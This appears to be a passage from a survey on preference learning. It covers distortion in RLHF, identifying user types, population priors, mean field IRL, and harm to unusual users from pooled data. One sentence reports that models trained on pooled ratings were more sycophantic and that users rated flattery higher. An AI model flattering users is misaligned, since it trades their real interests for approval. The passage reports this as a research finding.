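A company that needs only the average reward might expect to learn it from one choice per person. This can also fail. Suppose the rationality parameter is 10, 60 per cent of users prefer A by 0.2, and 40 per cent prefer B by 0.5. Users who prefer A choose it 88 per cent of the time, and users who prefer B choose A 0.7 per cent of the time. A therefore wins 53 per cent of comparisons, although B is better on average by

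$$0.4\times0.5-0.6\times0.2=0.08.$$

The softmax curve causes the error because it flattens as the difference in utility grows. A preference of 0.5 is two and a half times as strong as one of 0.2, but it raises the chance of choosing the better option only from 88 to 99 per cent. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the option that won most comparisons would always have the higher average utility.

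Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how large this error can be. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and define distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. With one comparison per user, they prove that every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

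which is about 5 when $\beta=10$.

An example with many options shows where this number comes from. Suppose 1 per cent of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 99 per cent value the special option at 0 and all the others at about 0.002. With $\beta=10$, these preferences balance exactly, so people choose each option in any pair half the time overall. The special option has an average utility of 0.01 and the rest have 0.002, but the data don't show which option is special, so with enough options any method will almost certainly miss it.

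Although the ratio in this case is 5, the loss is only 0.008 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the 60–40 example, the loss is ten times larger, but the ratio is only 1.67 if each user's less preferred option is worth nothing to them. A high distortion therefore does not always mean a large loss for users.

The worst-case distortion also depends on the training method. Gölz and colleagues show that for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it is at least about $\beta$ and at most on the order of $\beta^2$ if training may change the language model freely. Developers usually keep the model close to its original version, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Nash learning from human feedback instead searches for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in comparisons. It achieves the best possible guarantee, about $\beta/2$, whether or not the model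 must stay close to the original.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues re-examine the exponential result for RLHF when the learned rewards are clipped (capped), and defend RLHF as a decent way to raise average utility. Clipping might improve RLHF, but it cannot get below the $\beta/2$ bound, which applies to every method when each user makes one comparison. More comparisons per user would not lower the bound for RLHF or Nash learning, because both methods pool all the comparisons without regard to who made them.

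### Recovering the average from repeated comparisons

If a method does record who made each comparison, repeated comparisons can show how strong each person's preference is. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) calculated how many comparisons a company needs from each context, meaning one person doing one task. When $\beta$ is fixed and known, ranking all the options correctly with high probability requires the number of comparisons per context to grow as $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options. This growth rate is also sufficient.

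An obvious method estimates each person's preference by maximum likelihood, restricts the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages over people. Aiyer and Shao prove that this method can need on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ comparisons per context. If someone's true preference is 1, the restriction lowers overestimates to 1 but doesn't change underestimates, so the average is too low. With $d$ comparisons per context, this bias is roughly $1/\sqrt d$, and adding more people does not reduce it.

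A better estimate removes most of the bias. If an option wins $W$ of $d$ comparisons, the estimated difference in utility is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\big(H_W-H_{d-W}\big),\qquad H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k,\quad H_0=0.$$

The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. In the 60–40 example, its expected average still favours A with nine comparisons per person but favours B with ten.

A gap ten times smaller needs only a fixed number of extra comparisons per context, but about 100 times as many contexts. But repeated comparisons are harder to get than new users. Aiyer and Shao cite a data release from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also assumes that answers are independent. If someone compares the same two replies ten times and always repeats their first answer,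 the company learns only which reply they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

Sometimes a company can avoid this problem by making the options more alike. The softmax curve is almost straight near 50 per cent, so small differences in reward affect choices nearly in proportion to their size. If the options in the 60–40 example were a tenth as different, A would win 48 per cent of comparisons, and the majority would correctly favour B. Separating 48 per cent from 50 by two standard errors would take about 2,700 comparisons, but each could come from a different person. This works when the reward is a weighted sum of features that the company can vary, such as price, and the company wants the average weight. It does not work for two finished replies from a language model, because the company cannot make them a tenth as different.

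### When the data reveal user types

Methods such as expectation-maximisation will fit user types to almost any data, but the result means little if several sets of types fit equally well.

Two choices from each person are not enough to recover even two types. For a choice between A and B, the data contain two independent numbers, such as the shares of people who choose A twice and once, but there are three unknowns: the size of one type and each type's probability of choosing A. For example, if 60 per cent of people choose A 83 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent choose it 1 per cent of the time, about half of all choices are for A and people repeat their choice about 82 per cent of the time, as in the divided population.

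A third choice from each person supplies the missing number and makes the types identifiable. In the divided population, 36.5 per cent of people choose A three times, compared with 33.9 per cent in the 60–40 mixture. Separating these figures by two standard errors requires data from about 1,400 people.

When people face the same choice each time, identifying $M$ types of people generally requires $2M-1$ choices from each person. Fewer are needed when the situations vary. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) proves that, in a simple case, three choices per person are enough if there are at least as many different situations as types and the types respond to them differently enough. For travellers, the situations could be different pairs of trains. If two types of traveller chose the same way from every pair, no number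 of pairs would distinguish them.

Habits make the problem harder. If everyone chooses at random the first time and then repeats their previous choice with probability 0.82, the first two choices look exactly like those of the divided population, although nobody has a lasting preference. The third choice matches the first 70 per cent of the time in the population with the habit and 82 per cent in the divided one. Kasahara and Shimotsu's general result requires at least six periods of data from each person when an assistant has to allow for both habits and types.

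In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) start with less information. Their researcher sees only how many people choose each option once, and knows in advance which options each type might choose. The observed shares $p$ are

$$p=M\pi,$$

where $M$ contains each type's choice probabilities and $\pi$ the size of each type. Apart from rare coincidences in those probabilities, the equation has one solution for $\pi$ if and only if each type can be matched with a different option that it might choose.

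For example, suppose a canteen serves a vegan meal, fish and steak. Vegans choose only the vegan meal, pescatarians choose that or fish, and everyone else might choose any of the three. Matching vegans with the vegan meal, pescatarians with fish and everyone else with steak meets the condition. If people who are vegan for their health and people who are vegan for ethical reasons were treated as separate types, no matching would meet it, because both types always choose the same meal.

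But to calculate the sizes, the canteen also needs the numbers in $M$, such as how often pescatarians choose fish. Once it has these from longer records, one choice per person can be enough. Similarly, if a company already knows that one type chooses A 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, it can infer from an even split of choices that the types are equally common. Kops and colleagues show that observing choices on several occasions can determine both the sizes and the probabilities.

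### What each user still has to supply

Knowing the distribution exactly can still leave one user's reward function uncertain. If half of all travellers have $w=0.5$ and half have $w=2$, a new traveller is equally likely to have either value based on the population data, and only evidence about that traveller can change those odds.

In the model used in *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022), each item is a list of $d$ features, and each user prefers items close to a personal ideal point. All users share one distance measure, so data from other people can help estimate it. This measure has $d(d+1)/2$ unknown numbers. With 10 features, the shared measure has 55 unknowns and each ideal point has 10.

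If users could say exactly how much closer one item was to their ideal point than another, a single user would have to answer 65 questions to determine both that point and the distance measure all users share. With 55 users, 11 questions each can be enough, because they divide the work of learning the shared measure. Adding more users can't reduce the number below 10 each, because other users' answers don't reveal a user's own ideal point. Real answers are less precise, so in practice each user has to answer more questions.

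Chidambaram and colleagues likewise point out that enough varied comparisons from one user determine that user's reward weights without data from other people, but that the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of weights.

### Why the population prior cannot settle every ambiguity

The limit is stricter when two reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. Let $\mathcal{D}_u$ be the user's record and $\mathcal{D}_o$ the records of other people. Once the user's reward function is fixed, other people's records do not affect the probability of the user's choices, so Bayes' rule gives

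$$\frac{P(r\mid\mathcal{D}_u,\mathcal{D}_o)}{P(r'\mid\mathcal{D}_u,\mathcal{D}_o)}=\frac{P(\mathcal{D}_u\mid r)}{P(\mathcal{D}_u\mid r')}\times\frac{P(r\mid\mathcal{D}_o)}{P(r'\mid\mathcal{D}_o)}.$$

If $r$ and $r'$ imply the same policy in the user's environment, every record has the same probability under both, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The odds between $r$ and $r'$ then stay equal to the prior odds from the population, however long the assistant watches the user.

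In the home-office example, potential shaping made a user who dreads going to the office behave exactly like an indifferent one. If the population prior gives these two reward functions odds of 7 to 3, the odds will still be 7 to 3 after we observe ten years of the user's commuting.

The population prior might have learned the right odds from other people, but not if they all face the same environment. Let $F$ be a possible distribution of reward functions, and let $\tilde F$ be the distribution that results from applying the same potential shaping to everyone. Each person's policy is the same under both, so

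$$P(\mathcal{D}_o\mid F)=\prod_i\int P(\mathcal{D}_i\mid r)\,dF(r)=P(\mathcal{D}_o\mid\tilde F).$$

A million commuters whose office is open could all be indifferent, could all dread the journey and enjoy leaving, or could be any mixture of the two. The data fit each of these populations equally well, so their relative odds depend on what the assistant assumed before it saw any data.

A fitted population prior can still look very certain. Suppose the assistant favours small rewards, as many methods do to avoid extreme estimates. For that reason alone, it will assign rewards of 0 to all million commuters rather than −9, 1 and 10, and report with high certainty that almost everyone is indifferent.

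In an earlier version of their paper, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (2006), Kasahara and Shimotsu note that identifying each user type's behaviour reduces the ambiguity about rewards to what it would be for a single decision-maker. The researcher then knows each type's policy exactly, but still cannot tell which of the compatible reward functions produced it.

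### Evidence that changes the odds

Data from other people can help identify a user's reward if some of those people have been in a different environment. Suppose the assistant has records of 1,000 commuters whose office closed, so that anyone who set off ended up back at home. 700 of them still set off half the time, and 300 stopped setting off. The 700 were indifferent and the 300 had the shaped reward, so the records support the population prior's odds of 7 to 3 in favor of indifference.

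A new user whose office is still open has the same odds, and the assistant cannot improve on them by watching the old routine. It can only predict that the user would set off with probability 0.35 on the first day after a closure. That is the correct average across users, but each user's true probability is either 0.5 or almost zero.

Once the new user's office closes, the population prior helps the assistant learn quickly. If the user sets off on the first day, the probability that they are indifferent rises from 70 to more than 99.9 per cent. If they stay at home, it falls to 54 per cent, and after five days at home it is down to 7 per cent.

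The assistant may also learn something from the user's other choices before the closure. Suppose half the commuters in the earlier closure usually bought fast train tickets and the other half bought slow ones. Of those who bought fast tickets, 50 per cent stopped setting off, compared with 10 per cent of those who bought slow ones. A new user who usually buys slow tickets then has a 10 per cent chance of having the shaped reward. This follows from Bayes' rule because the assistant is now comparing reward functions that cover both tickets and the office, and the user's ticket purchases are more probable under some of them than others. But the assistant could learn the connection only from people whose behaviour had revealed how they felt about the office.

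As with the travellers who had the train app, all this assumes the closure affected a typical group. If companies closed the offices their staff liked least, 30 per cent would be too high for everyone else.

The assistant can ask questions to get evidence that the old routine does not provide. A user can say that they dread going to the office, and the assistant can check how reliable such statements are by comparing other people's answers with what they did after a closure. Without either kind of evidence, the assistant has to rely on an assumption, such as that setting off and staying at home are equally rewarding. It cannot test that assumption, or detect a bias that everyone shares, by observing more people in the same environment.

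### When people respond to one another

The calculations so far assume that one person's choices do not affect another's rewards. On a crowded road they do, because each driver slows down the others. A mean field game models how the overall distribution of such a population, called the mean field, affects each person, rather than modeling every interaction between individuals.

In *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017) applied IRL to a whole population, treating it as a single decision-maker whose state is the distribution of people and whose reward is the average reward. They modeled which topics people posted about on social media, and report that their approach predicted changes in the population's activity significantly better than the methods they compared it with.

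Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that this treatment is valid only when everyone cooperates to maximise the average reward. Otherwise the population settles into a Nash equilibrium, in which each person does what is best for themselves given what everyone else does. The average reward in an equilibrium can be lower than the best achievable, so a method that assumes the population is maximising it will infer the wrong rewards.

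Suppose drivers choose between a motorway that always takes 45 minutes and a main road that takes $60x$ minutes when a share $x$ of drivers use it. They care only about their own travel time. In equilibrium both routes take equally long, so 75 per cent of drivers use the main road.

An observer who thinks the drivers are cooperating will find this puzzling. To minimise the average travel time, only 37.5 per cent should take the main road. The observer can explain the extra traffic by supposing that each driver enjoys the main road by an amount worth $b$ minutes. The drivers would then jointly minimise

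$$45(1-x)+60x^2-bx,$$

and the minimum is at $x=0.75$ only if $b=45$. The model fits the crowd's behaviour perfectly, but the true value of $b$ is zero.

If the motorway journey time falls to 30 minutes, the observer will predict that 62.5 per cent of drivers use the main road, but only 50 per cent will. The error is worse for an assistant that uses the inferred reward to choose a route for one driver. The assistant would send the driver down the main road even when that took 40 minutes longer than the motorway.

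Chen and colleagues instead use the records of individuals. Their method estimates the mean field from those records, holds it fixed, and searches for a reward function under which each person's behaviour is the best response to that mean field. For the drivers, the method compares the two routes at their actual travel times. Both take 45 minutes, so it doesn't need to assume that anyone enjoys the main road.

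The individual-level method was tested on five small simulated models, each with 100 agents. Two of the models were cooperative. In the other three, the rewards it inferred led to nearly the same behaviour as the true rewards, while the population-level method made larger errors. The population-level method's errors were also larger when the environment worked differently. Both methods did well in the cooperative models, but the individual-level method needed fewer runs because each run gave it 100 trajectories and gave the population-level method only one.

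Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the individual method's solutions include the true reward function, but they still include a reward of zero everywhere, as they did for a single user who always takes a best action. Their model also assumes that everyone has the same reward function. If drivers valued their time differently, the assistant would have to separate those differences from the effects of traffic, which would require records of the same driver's choices at different levels of congestion.

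## When other people's data misleads the assistant

An assistant with an accurate model of how preferences vary across a population can still serve an individual user badly. Transfer is harmful when a user gets worse results than if the assistant had ignored other people's data.

A traveller with $w=0.2$ would accept only 12 extra minutes to save £10, and prefers the fast train A to the cheap train B by 0.7 hours. The population mean of $w$ is 1. The traveller's own choices give an estimate of 0.2 with a sampling variance of 0.25, about what eight choices between A and B would provide.

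If the population prior has a variance of 0.01, partial pooling gives $w=0.97$ and the assistant books B. If the variance is 1, partial pooling gives $w=0.36$ and the assistant books A. The population mean and the traveller's record are the same in both cases, so the bookings differ only because of the assumed variance. A variance of 0.01 implies that almost everyone has $w$ between 0.8 and 1.2, so the assistant treats the traveller's choices as noise. It would need about 140 similar choices to book A.

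Even a correct prior harms some users. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance the assistant assumes, $\sigma^2$ the sampling variance and $k=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ the weight on the user's own estimate. For a user with preference $w$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-k)^2(w-\mu)^2+k^2\sigma^2.$$

Without pooling it is $\sigma^2$. Pooling is therefore harmful when $(w-\mu)^2>2\tau^2+\sigma^2$. If $w$ really has a variance of 0.25 across users, and everyone's record is as long as this traveller's, the results are:

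| Variance of the prior | Estimate for this traveller | Train booked | Users whose expected error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (too narrow) | 0.97 | B | 30% |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.60 | A | 8% |
| 1 (too wide) | 0.36 | A | 0.3% |

The narrow prior makes the estimate worse for nearly a third of users, but it lowers the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.23. A company that checked only the average would conclude that pooling had helped.

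A narrow prior also makes users look alike. In the train example, travellers whose own choices suggest $w=0.2$ and $w=2$ get pooled estimates of 0.97 and 1.04, so the assistant makes the same bookings for both. *Beyond Knowledge Transfer* (2026) gives a general version of this effect for recommender systems. If a shared component has weight $\lambda$ in everyone's recommendations, the probability that a recommendation comes from any given set of items can differ by at most $1-\lambda$ between two users. The paper does not estimate $\lambda$ for real systems, so it explains how the effect arises but not how common it is.

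### Who loses from pooling

Personalised models are supposed to avoid this problem, but they can inherit it from their training data. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, measured how often reward models predicted the choices of people with common and rare preferences. They used PersonalLLM's simulated users and a second benchmark called DSP:

| Method | PersonalLLM, rare | PersonalLLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
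|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO, another personalised method | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so a score of 34 suggests that the model often predicts the majority's choice for people who want the opposite. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective, which adds up errors over all comparisons, so common preferences dominate it.

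Their method, PAFO, first trains a specialised model for each group. It then trains a single model to reproduce each specialised model's predictions for its group's members, so PAFO needs group labels only during training. They argue that reweighting tends to help minorities at the majority's expense. That happened on DSP, where the majority scored 2.4 points lower than with standard training, but not on PersonalLLM. Reweighting also achieved most of PAFO's improvement on both benchmarks.

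Evidence from real users is less alarming, at least for language models. *P-GenRM* (2026) divided PRISM's users into groups of very different sizes. Accuracy was 65.3 per cent over all comparisons and 65.2 per cent when every group counted equally, so it was not noticeably lower for small groups. Accuracy within groups ranged from 58 to 75 per cent, but half of the groups had 105 comparisons or fewer, and chance could produce much of that range. The method also formed the groups itself, and users in a small group may not have unusual preferences.

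In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much users lose when their data is pooled. They brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk to four language models without knowing which was which. The pooled model was trained on everyone's old ratings together, and the personalised model also learned a short description of each participant. Participants preferred the personalised model's first reply in 31.8 per cent of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5 per cent. After whole conversations, they rated the personalised model only 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. The average participant therefore lost little from pooling, although a few may have lost a lot.

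Pooled ratings can also mislead an assistant about all its users at once. The two models trained on ratings were more sycophantic than the others, and participants rated sycophantic replies higher. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward sycophancy in a short test even if it harms them later.

The evidence of harm to minorities is stronger for recommender systems, perhaps because people's tastes in films or music differ more than their judgements of a reply. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) cites earlier findings that people with niche tastes get worse recommendations. It found very active niche users in large datasets, and giving their data more weight improved recommendations. Their data was more useful than that of less active niche users, both for niche users and overall.

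A theorem in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes an extreme case. If the majority and the minority like entirely different items and the system explores too little, every majority user gets their favourite item while minority users get popular items they do not like. The system then learns too little about the minority to correct its recommendations.

### A population prior with safeguards

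In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) designed CODuel, a method that learns from other users but can stop relying on them. They tested it on a simulated tutoring service. Students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the tutor picks two of six teaching styles, such as a proof or a worked example, and the student chooses between the two answers.

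The reward for an answer is a weighted sum of seven features. Six of them identify the style, and the seventh is another model's rating of how well that style suits the question. Each student has their own hidden weights, and CODuel's prior for these weights after $n$ completed sessions is

$$\lambda_n\,\mathcal N(0,v_0I)+(1-\lambda_n)\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(\mu_k,\Sigma_k),\qquad \lambda_n\ge\frac{20}{20+n}.$$

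The bell curves in the sum describe patterns among earlier students, and CODuel refits them after every session with a version of expectation-maximisation. The first term is a broad bell curve for students unlike any seen so far. Its weight falls from at least 50 per cent after 20 students to about 5 per cent after 350.

Reserving a small part of the prior for a wider curve can let the assistant correct itself much sooner. Suppose the travel assistant gives 95 per cent of its prior to the narrow curve with variance 0.01 and 5 per cent to one with variance 1. If the traveller's choices keep pointing to $w=0.2$, the assistant switches to train A after about 30 choices instead of 140, though the traveller still gets the wrong train until then.

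With each new student, CODuel works as follows:

1. It starts from the population prior. After every choice, it updates the student's weights within each component and gives more probability to the components that explain the choices better.
2. To pick a pair of answers, it adds the expected loss from showing them now to the expected loss over the remaining questions, given what the choice would reveal. It may therefore show a slightly worse pair if the student's choice would show which component fits.
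3. A second learner, which uses only the current student's choices, predicts the same choices. CODuel lets the population learner pick the answers only if it has predicted completed students' choices better on average. At least eight sessions must be complete, and the average advantage must exceed half a standard error.

The third step is called the evidence gate. When it is closed, the second learner picks the answers.

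### How well the safeguards worked

Puech and colleagues measured regret, which is how much worse the two displayed answers were than the best one for that student. Some regret is unavoidable because the tutor has to show two different answers. The researchers then calculated how much of the avoidable regret under random selection each method removed.

The experiments used three rosters of 350 simulated students. The first drew its students from only eight written profiles. In the other two, every student had a different combination of traits, such as preferred length and tone. Students in the third also had two quirks each, such as disliking numbered lists.

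| Method | Eight profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Learning from each student alone | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Pulling students towards a learned mean (HierTS) | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| One model for everyone | 17% | 31% | 33% |
| Best weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Pulling students towards a mean hurt performance on the first roster but improved it on the other two. Students on the first roster had less in common, with preferences shared by everyone accounting for 7 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 13 per cent on the others. Adjusting the prior's variance to suit the first roster raised HierTS's score only to 24 per cent, so a badly chosen variance does not fully explain the failure.

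Changing CODuel's own prior is a more direct test. Replacing the mixture with one narrow type raised avoidable regret by 30, 9 and 12 per cent on the three rosters. Replacing it with a single bell curve whose spread CODuel learned from the data raised regret by 7 per cent on the first roster and lowered it by about 2 per cent on the other two. In this benchmark, estimating the spread of preferences mattered more than sorting students into types.

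The gate mattered most in a separate numerical simulation where users shared no pattern, so there was nothing to learn from other people. Without the gate, CODuel had 13 per cent more avoidable regret than learning from each user alone; with it, the difference was under 1 per cent. The other methods that shared data between users exceeded the same baseline by 48 to 207 per cent. But when the researchers scrambled the style labels separately for each simulated student, removing the gate made no clear difference. On the roster with combined traits, removing it reduced regret by 1.5 per cent.

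The gate also does not test whether the population model suits the current user. If the model predicts most completed students well, the gate stays open even when the model describes the current user badly. That user then depends on the reserved component.

A separate gate for each user would need time to work. For the traveller with $w=0.2$, predictions based on $w=0.97$ lose about 0.16 units of log-likelihood per choice between A and B. Even if the gate compared them with predictions based on the correct value, it would need about 19 choices on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against them, and a tutoring session has only 24 questions.

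All of this evidence comes from the preferences of students simulated by a language model. The only people who checked the simulation were two of the authors, one of whom had written the student profiles. They judged 204 comparisons, agreeing with the simulated students on 74 and 73 per cent of them and with each other on 70 per cent. This supports the view that the simulated students fit their written profiles, but real students may have different preferences.

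The simulation may also make pooling look more useful than it is. When Kirk and colleagues had a language model imitate their participants, the imitated conversations were much more alike than the real ones. Even when given a participant's actual conversations, the language model identified which of four models the participant liked best only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

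Gains also varied between students. On the first roster, CODuel's score ranged from 29 per cent for a student retaking the course to 61 per cent for a humanities graduate. Every profile scored higher with CODuel than with CoLSTIM, which learns from each student alone, though the retaking student gained only 4 points. But each profile made up about an eighth of the roster, so this result does not show what happens to a student whose preferences only one in a hundred share. Puech and colleagues give no guarantee against harmful transfer.

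### When the records are out of date

A population prior can also mislead because people have changed since the assistant collected the data. Suppose the true mean of $w$ falls from 1 to 0.6, but the assistant still uses 1. If a new user's own choices get a weight of 0.2, the prior gets the other 0.8, and the outdated mean adds 0.32 to the assistant's estimate for that user. After 40 choices, the weight on the user's own choices is 0.83, and the outdated mean adds only about 0.07.

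CODuel assumes that the population does not change. If it did, the gate could react slowly because it averages over all completed sessions. Suppose the population learner gained one unit of log-likelihood in each of 300 sessions and then lost one unit in every later session. The gate would stay open for nearly 300 more students, although refitting the prior might reduce the losses sooner. Averaging over only recent sessions would make the gate react faster, but its decisions would be noisier.

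Kirk and colleagues' results from returning participants suggest that broad preferences can be fairly stable. When shown what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 per cent of participants agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though most had started using language models more often. But it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47 per cent edited the statement, mostly in small ways. Old ratings also remained useful. The personalised model scored 5.8 points higher than an untrained one, but the pooled model also scored 4.3 points higher than the untrained one, so most of what lasted was common to many participants.

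These preferences were about how a chatbot should behave, but a traveller's $w$ may change much faster after a pay rise or the birth of a child.

### The privacy cost

Recording choices anonymously protects people's privacy but shows little about how they differ, so an assistant usually has to record who made each choice. It could then keep only the population's mean and variance, which reveal little about any one person among thousands. But CODuel stores the choices from every completed session because it refits its models to them.

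The people this harms are not always the ones who benefit. In the tutoring service, each student visits once, so their record helps only later students. The first eight students cannot benefit from population data because the gate is still closed. Over the last quarter of arrivals, CODuel had 27 to 31 per cent less avoidable regret than learning from each student alone. A travel assistant with returning customers would spread the benefits more evenly.

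Protecting unusual users can conflict with protecting their privacy. When the existing components fit a session badly, CODuel creates a new component from that session alone, and can keep it with the support of little more than one person. The new component helps the next user with similar preferences, but it may come close to describing the first user. Requiring more people per component would reduce that risk but give unusual users less help.

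Other people's records also let an assistant infer things that a new user has not told it. In the commuting example, the type of ticket someone bought was evidence of whether they dreaded going to the office. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of personalising a model. Methods based on explicit ratings or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 53. Inferences about psychological characteristics were among the least acceptable.

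The survey covered the use of a person's own data but had no question about whether they would let that data shape a service for strangers. The participants had also agreed to let researchers link their answers across two studies, so they may be more comfortable with data collection than most people.

### Choosing how strongly to rely on other people

The case for a strong prior is that it prevents errors when the assistant knows little about a user. In the train example, with a true variance of 0.25, the average squared error is:

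| Choices from each user | Prior variance 0.01 | Prior variance 0.25 | Prior variance 1 | No pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After two choices, the narrow prior is more accurate than the wide one. Early errors matter because someone who gets several bad bookings may stop using the assistant before it learns what they want.

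The errors from a narrow prior fall on the same people every time. A traveller with $w=0.2$ gets the wrong train on journey after journey, while a typical traveller is hardly affected. A wide prior makes the assistant somewhat less accurate for typical users at first, but this loss nearly disappears by 40 choices, when the narrow prior still does badly for unusual users. If the assistant is unsure how much preferences vary and expects to keep its users, it should therefore err towards a wide prior. The argument for a narrow prior is stronger for a service that people use only once or twice.

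Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, point out that some users can be poorly served even if their estimated reward functions are right, because it is harder to train policies for them. Their method starts training for such a user from a policy already trained for someone else, then gives each user whichever policy scores highest under their own reward function. This uses other people's data to help an unusual user without changing the estimate of what that user wants. With simulated users of walking robots, satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative.

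A company can check for harmful transfer by hiding some of each existing user's choices, as it would to set the strength of the prior. It then predicts the hidden choices with and without pooling and compares the results. It should report the results separately for users far from the mean, and identify those users only from the choices it did not hide, so that random errors in the hidden choices do not affect who counts as unusual.

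Other people's data may be misleading the assistant about a user when the pooled estimate and the user's own record lead to different bookings. For the traveller with $w=0.2$, the narrow prior favours train B, but their own eight choices favour A. If a wrong booking would be serious, the assistant can ask the traveller before it buys the ticket.
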